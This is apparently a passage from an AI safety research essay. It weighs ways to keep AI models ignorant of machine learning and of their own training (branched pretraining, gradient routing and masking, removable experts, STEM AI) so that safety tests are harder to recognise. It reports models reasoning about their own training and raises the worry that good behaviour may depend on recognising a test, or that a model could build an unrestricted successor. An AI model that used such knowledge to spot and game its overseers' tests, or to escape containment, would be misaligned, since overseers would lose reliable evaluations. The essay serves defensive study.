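In the other example, Claude Mythos 5.2 reasoned in detail about how GRPO reinforces different behaviours. GRPO is a published training method that has a model attempt the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above average. Both models were using general knowledge of how training works. A filter for particular tests could hide what those tests look for, but it would leave that general knowledge in place, including the fact that training changes a model.

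This arrangement keeps almost every use except research on the tests themselves. Cam mentions routing as an alternative to filtering. Routing would put the details in a removable part of the model, so safety researchers could still use those details.

### Teaching machine learning to a copy

Millidge's plan is to screen an ignorant model before teaching it more. A company could follow this plan but teach only a copy of the model. Customers would use the ignorant model, with documentation and web search where they need them, and the company's researchers would use the informed copy.

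Training two models from scratch takes 200% of the computing power of one run. If the two share the first 90% of a run and differ only in the last 10%, the total is 90 + 10 + 10 = 110%. In general, n versions that share everything except a final fraction b of the run cost

1 + (n − 1) × b

times as much as one. Five versions with a 10% branch cost 140% instead of 500%. The formula covers only pretraining. Each version also needs its own post-training and safety tests, and its own computers to run on, which is wasteful if few people use it.

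A branch this late has limited room for a large subject. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested branching and mixed ordinary text into the last stage so that the models would not forget what they already knew. One experiment used two batches of ordinary text for every batch on the new subject. At that ratio, the last 10% of a 20-trillion-token run would have room for about 670 billion tokens on machine learning, or 3.3% of the whole run. That is plenty for papers and textbooks, but much less than the 9.3% of pretraining text that the blocklist in *Alignment Pretraining* flagged, so a developer who had used such a broad filter couldn't put back all the text it removed.

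Some evidence suggests that small models can learn a subject this late. Roland and colleagues first tested this on children's stories sorted by topic, and scored each model by how much training an ordinary model needed to predict the same stories equally well. The branched models scored 1.03 on the topics they learned late, slightly better than an ordinary model trained on everything, but only 0.87 on the other stories. Part of that loss arose because the design gave each branched model fewer training steps than the ordinary one. With models of 800 million parameters and more realistic subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp), branching did about as well as training a separate filtered model for each subject.

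Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) provide similar evidence in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained models of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia without its biology articles, then taught them biology to see how long the ignorance would last. After about 85 million tokens of biology text, one model predicted such text as well as an ordinary model whose training data contained roughly 137 million tokens of it.

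These results measure how well a model predicts text, and a model can learn to predict machine-learning papers without learning to judge which experiment is worth running. Shilov and colleagues also cite studies suggesting that models may learn a subject less well after pretraining than during it. An ordinary model learns statistics, programming and machine learning together throughout pretraining. Nobody knows whether a model that learns machine learning only in a final stage would connect it to the other two as thoroughly, or whether any difference would shrink or grow in a frontier model.

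That uncertainty matters a great deal to the developer. If late teaching worked perfectly, the capability cost in the earlier example would fall from 0.134 to about 0.014, not counting the extra computing power. If the copy closed only three quarters of the gap in research performance, the capability cost would be about 0.044.

The cheap version of this plan, which separates the two models during pretraining, also weakens the screening. The model that the company screens would have different training text and different post-training from the one that does research. To screen the same model that will later do research, the company has to finish the ignorant model and test it before teaching it machine learning. It would then probably have to repeat some of the post-training, since further training on papers can make a model a worse assistant.

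### Putting the knowledge in a removable part

A developer could also train one model and confine its machine-learning knowledge to a removable part. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to do this. In ordinary training, every piece of text adjusts all the model's parameters, using gradients that show how to change each one to reduce the error. With gradient routing, each kind of text adjusts only the parameters the developer has chosen for it.

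Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking, which works as follows.

1. Reserve a small part of every layer for the subject. In the Wikipedia experiment, this was 1 of the 32 attention heads, which relate words to one another, and 64 of the 4,096 other processing units.
2. Sort the training text into three groups: text on the subject, text that is clearly about something else, and everything uncertain.
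3. For text on the subject, run the whole model and calculate all the gradients, then set the gradients for the main part to zero. Only the reserved part learns.
4. For text that is clearly about something else, switch the reserved part off, so that the main part learns to work without it.
5. For uncertain text, train the whole model in the ordinary way.
6. When training ends, set the reserved part to zero to get the ignorant model, or leave it in place to keep the informed one.

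A toy model with two parameters shows why the third step matters. Its output is m + r, where m is the main part and r is the reserved part. Suppose m is 3, r is 0, and the right output for some text on the subject is 5. Ordinary training would adjust both, perhaps to 4 and 1, and deleting r would then leave 4, so half of what the model learned from the text would remain. If the gradient for m is set to zero, training moves r to 2 and leaves m at 3, so deleting r returns the output to 3 and removes everything the model learned from the text.

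The Wikipedia experiment compared this method with two filters. One removed only articles classified as biology, and the other also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less computing power an ordinary model would have needed to predict each kind of text equally well. The goal was to remove biology, so the figure should be high for biology and low for other subjects.

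| Text | Biology filter | Broad filter | Gradient masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography, history | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The negative figures arise because the filtered models trained on extra general text in place of what the filters removed. Gradient masking removed biology most completely and reduced general ability only slightly, though 5% is not trivial at the frontier, where making up the loss on a $1 billion training run would take roughly another $50 million. It damaged neighbouring subjects much more than the biology filter did. For machine learning, those subjects are statistics and numerical programming, which customers use far more than machine learning itself.

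The method also weakened the version that kept the knowledge. Before removal, the model had only as much biology knowledge as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computing power, which would make it useless for research. When Shilov and colleagues loosened the masking and enlarged the reserved part, that figure rose to 70%, and removal still set the model back by 88% on biology. A developer therefore has to choose between making the informed version better at research and removing the knowledge more thoroughly.

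These figures are nonetheless much better than earlier ones. Cloud and colleagues tried to remove virology from a model with 700 million parameters by routing 20 words, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the reserved part raised the model's prediction error by 1.69 on texts about biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web pages, so it damaged general ability more than the targeted knowledge. They repaired the model with a little training on ordinary text, then retrained it on two biology examples to see whether the knowledge would come back. The error was then 0.18 above its original level on the biology texts and 0.03 above it on ordinary pages.

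Routing's main advantage is that it still works when some labels are missing. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one place in a model. Related words they had not routed, such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", became associated with that place too. Once part of a model specialises in a subject, it also tends to absorb what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject. Roland and colleagues tested this by removing half of their labels. On the subjects they wanted to remove, their routed model performed only as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while a filtered model performed as well as one 85% of the way through.

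This could help a good deal with machine learning, since filters would miss much of the relevant text. But absorption might also take in knowledge that the developer wants to keep. If absorption around "California" also takes in Texas, then absorption around "backpropagation" may take in a good part of calculus and numerical programming. None of these experiments tried to remove machine learning, so the size of this problem is unknown.

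Roland and colleagues built their models with a separate module for each subject, which they could switch on or off in any combination. One training run replaced five runs on filtered data, and the results were close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They warn that closely entangled subjects may be impossible to separate, that the method would complicate a frontier company's training, and that they don't know how it interacts with post-training.

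Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, offer a partial answer on post-training with a method that works on mixture-of-experts models that have already been trained. These models contain many small networks called experts and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The researchers copied the experts that the router selected unusually often for hazardous text, weakened the originals, and trained only the copies on hazardous text. They trained the original experts on general text with the copies switched off. Then they deleted the copies and lightly corrected the model further to suppress the hazardous knowledge that remained.

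In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, this deletion lowered the score on a test of hazardous biology by 48.4 points and changed the MMLU score by less than 3. After ordinary further training on 250 million tokens, the biology score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. With the best competing method, which alters a model's existing parameters to suppress the knowledge, it rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original 83.2%. So the removal partly survived this further training. Because the method doesn't need a new pretraining run, it would also be the cheapest way to try removing machine-learning knowledge from a strong model.

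If a model's machine-learning knowledge were in a removable part, a developer could give the model the same tasks with and without that knowledge. This would be a useful safety test, and nobody seems to have published it. If the model behaved well with the knowledge and badly without it, its good behaviour might depend on recognising the test. The removal might also have caused the bad behaviour by damaging the model or taking away what it learned from text about how an AI should behave. But a comparison of two separately trained models would be harder to interpret, because they would differ in many more ways.

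### Models for restricted fields

The most drastic option is to give up on a general model. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a proposal called STEM AI, in which developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also inspect its internal workings to check that it wasn't reasoning about anything else. Because the model would have very little information about people, it should be much less able to deceive them.

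Hubinger considered competitiveness one of the proposal's biggest obstacles, because confining a model to these subjects could rule out most of what people want from advanced AI. But some purely technical problems are worth a great deal. A model that could predict how proteins fold, design molecular-scale machines or help to cure major diseases might earn more than any other kind of AI. It might even give its owner a large enough lead to invest heavily in making other systems safe. It was unclear whether developers could train such a model efficiently, because that depended on how hard science is for machine learning compared with language.

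One obstacle would be a shortage of data. The science and technology text in the *Olmix* collection would supply only a few per cent of the training data that recent open models used, and much of it mentions people. A developer could make up some of the difference with problems that a computer can generate and check, which works well for mathematics but badly for medicine. The model would also be poor at the conversation, writing and office work that most customers want. Even writing a payroll program requires some understanding of what employers and employees want.

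STEM AI also withholds different knowledge than a machine learning filter does. Neural networks are a branch of engineering, so the model could know exactly how training works but nothing about its human overseers. A developer would have to remove machine learning as well to make the model self-ignorant.

Hubinger also argued that a model that can't think about people can't help align AI with what people want, but that its discoveries might make powerful AI easier to build. Limiting the model to its subjects might not contain it either, because it could design another model without the same restrictions.

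### How removed knowledge can return

A model can learn some of the withheld knowledge from the training itself, as well as by working it out or reading about it. GLM-5.3 reasoned about its own training in tasks that did not mention training. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that this reasoning grew out of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results.

Deliberate teaching is the most reliable way to restore the withheld knowledge. After Shilov and colleagues used gradient masking to remove biology from a model, it needed 92 million tokens of biology text to catch up with an ordinary model. That is seven times as many as a model needed after a conventional method had suppressed the same knowledge, but training on that much text is still easy for anyone who has a copy of the model. Late teaching is easy enough to make branching practical for the developer, so a thief could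 also use it to restore the knowledge.

### Which systems stay informed

Branching and removable parts both leave the knowledge in the model that does AI research, which is likely to be the company's most capable one. They protect against the customers' copies but not against the model that could do the most harm. An agreement that covers only public models has the same problem, as would a company that sold a STEM AI while keeping a general model for its own research.

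Withholding the knowledge from only some models still serves some of the purpose. Because only a few thousand employees would use the research model, the company can monitor it far more closely than a public model with millions of users, and can keep it off the open web. The company can also compare the informed model with the ignorant one. But it could monitor the research model just as closely without the ignorant version, and the comparison can provide only a warning sign.

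A company could reverse the arrangement by keeping its strongest model ignorant and teaching machine learning to a weaker one. The weaker model would plan the experiments and interpret the results, while the stronger one would speed up programs described as ordinary numerical code. This would keep the knowledge from the most dangerous system, but the company, unlike its competitors, would lose its best model's judgement at the steps where it is hardest to replace.

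Of these arrangements, only narrow removal could be applied to the strongest model and still leave it useful for most AI research. The model would know what it is and how training works, so it would be far from the self-ignorance that Millidge proposed. The company would also have to keep the model from working on the tests, and store the tests' designs and results where it can't read them.
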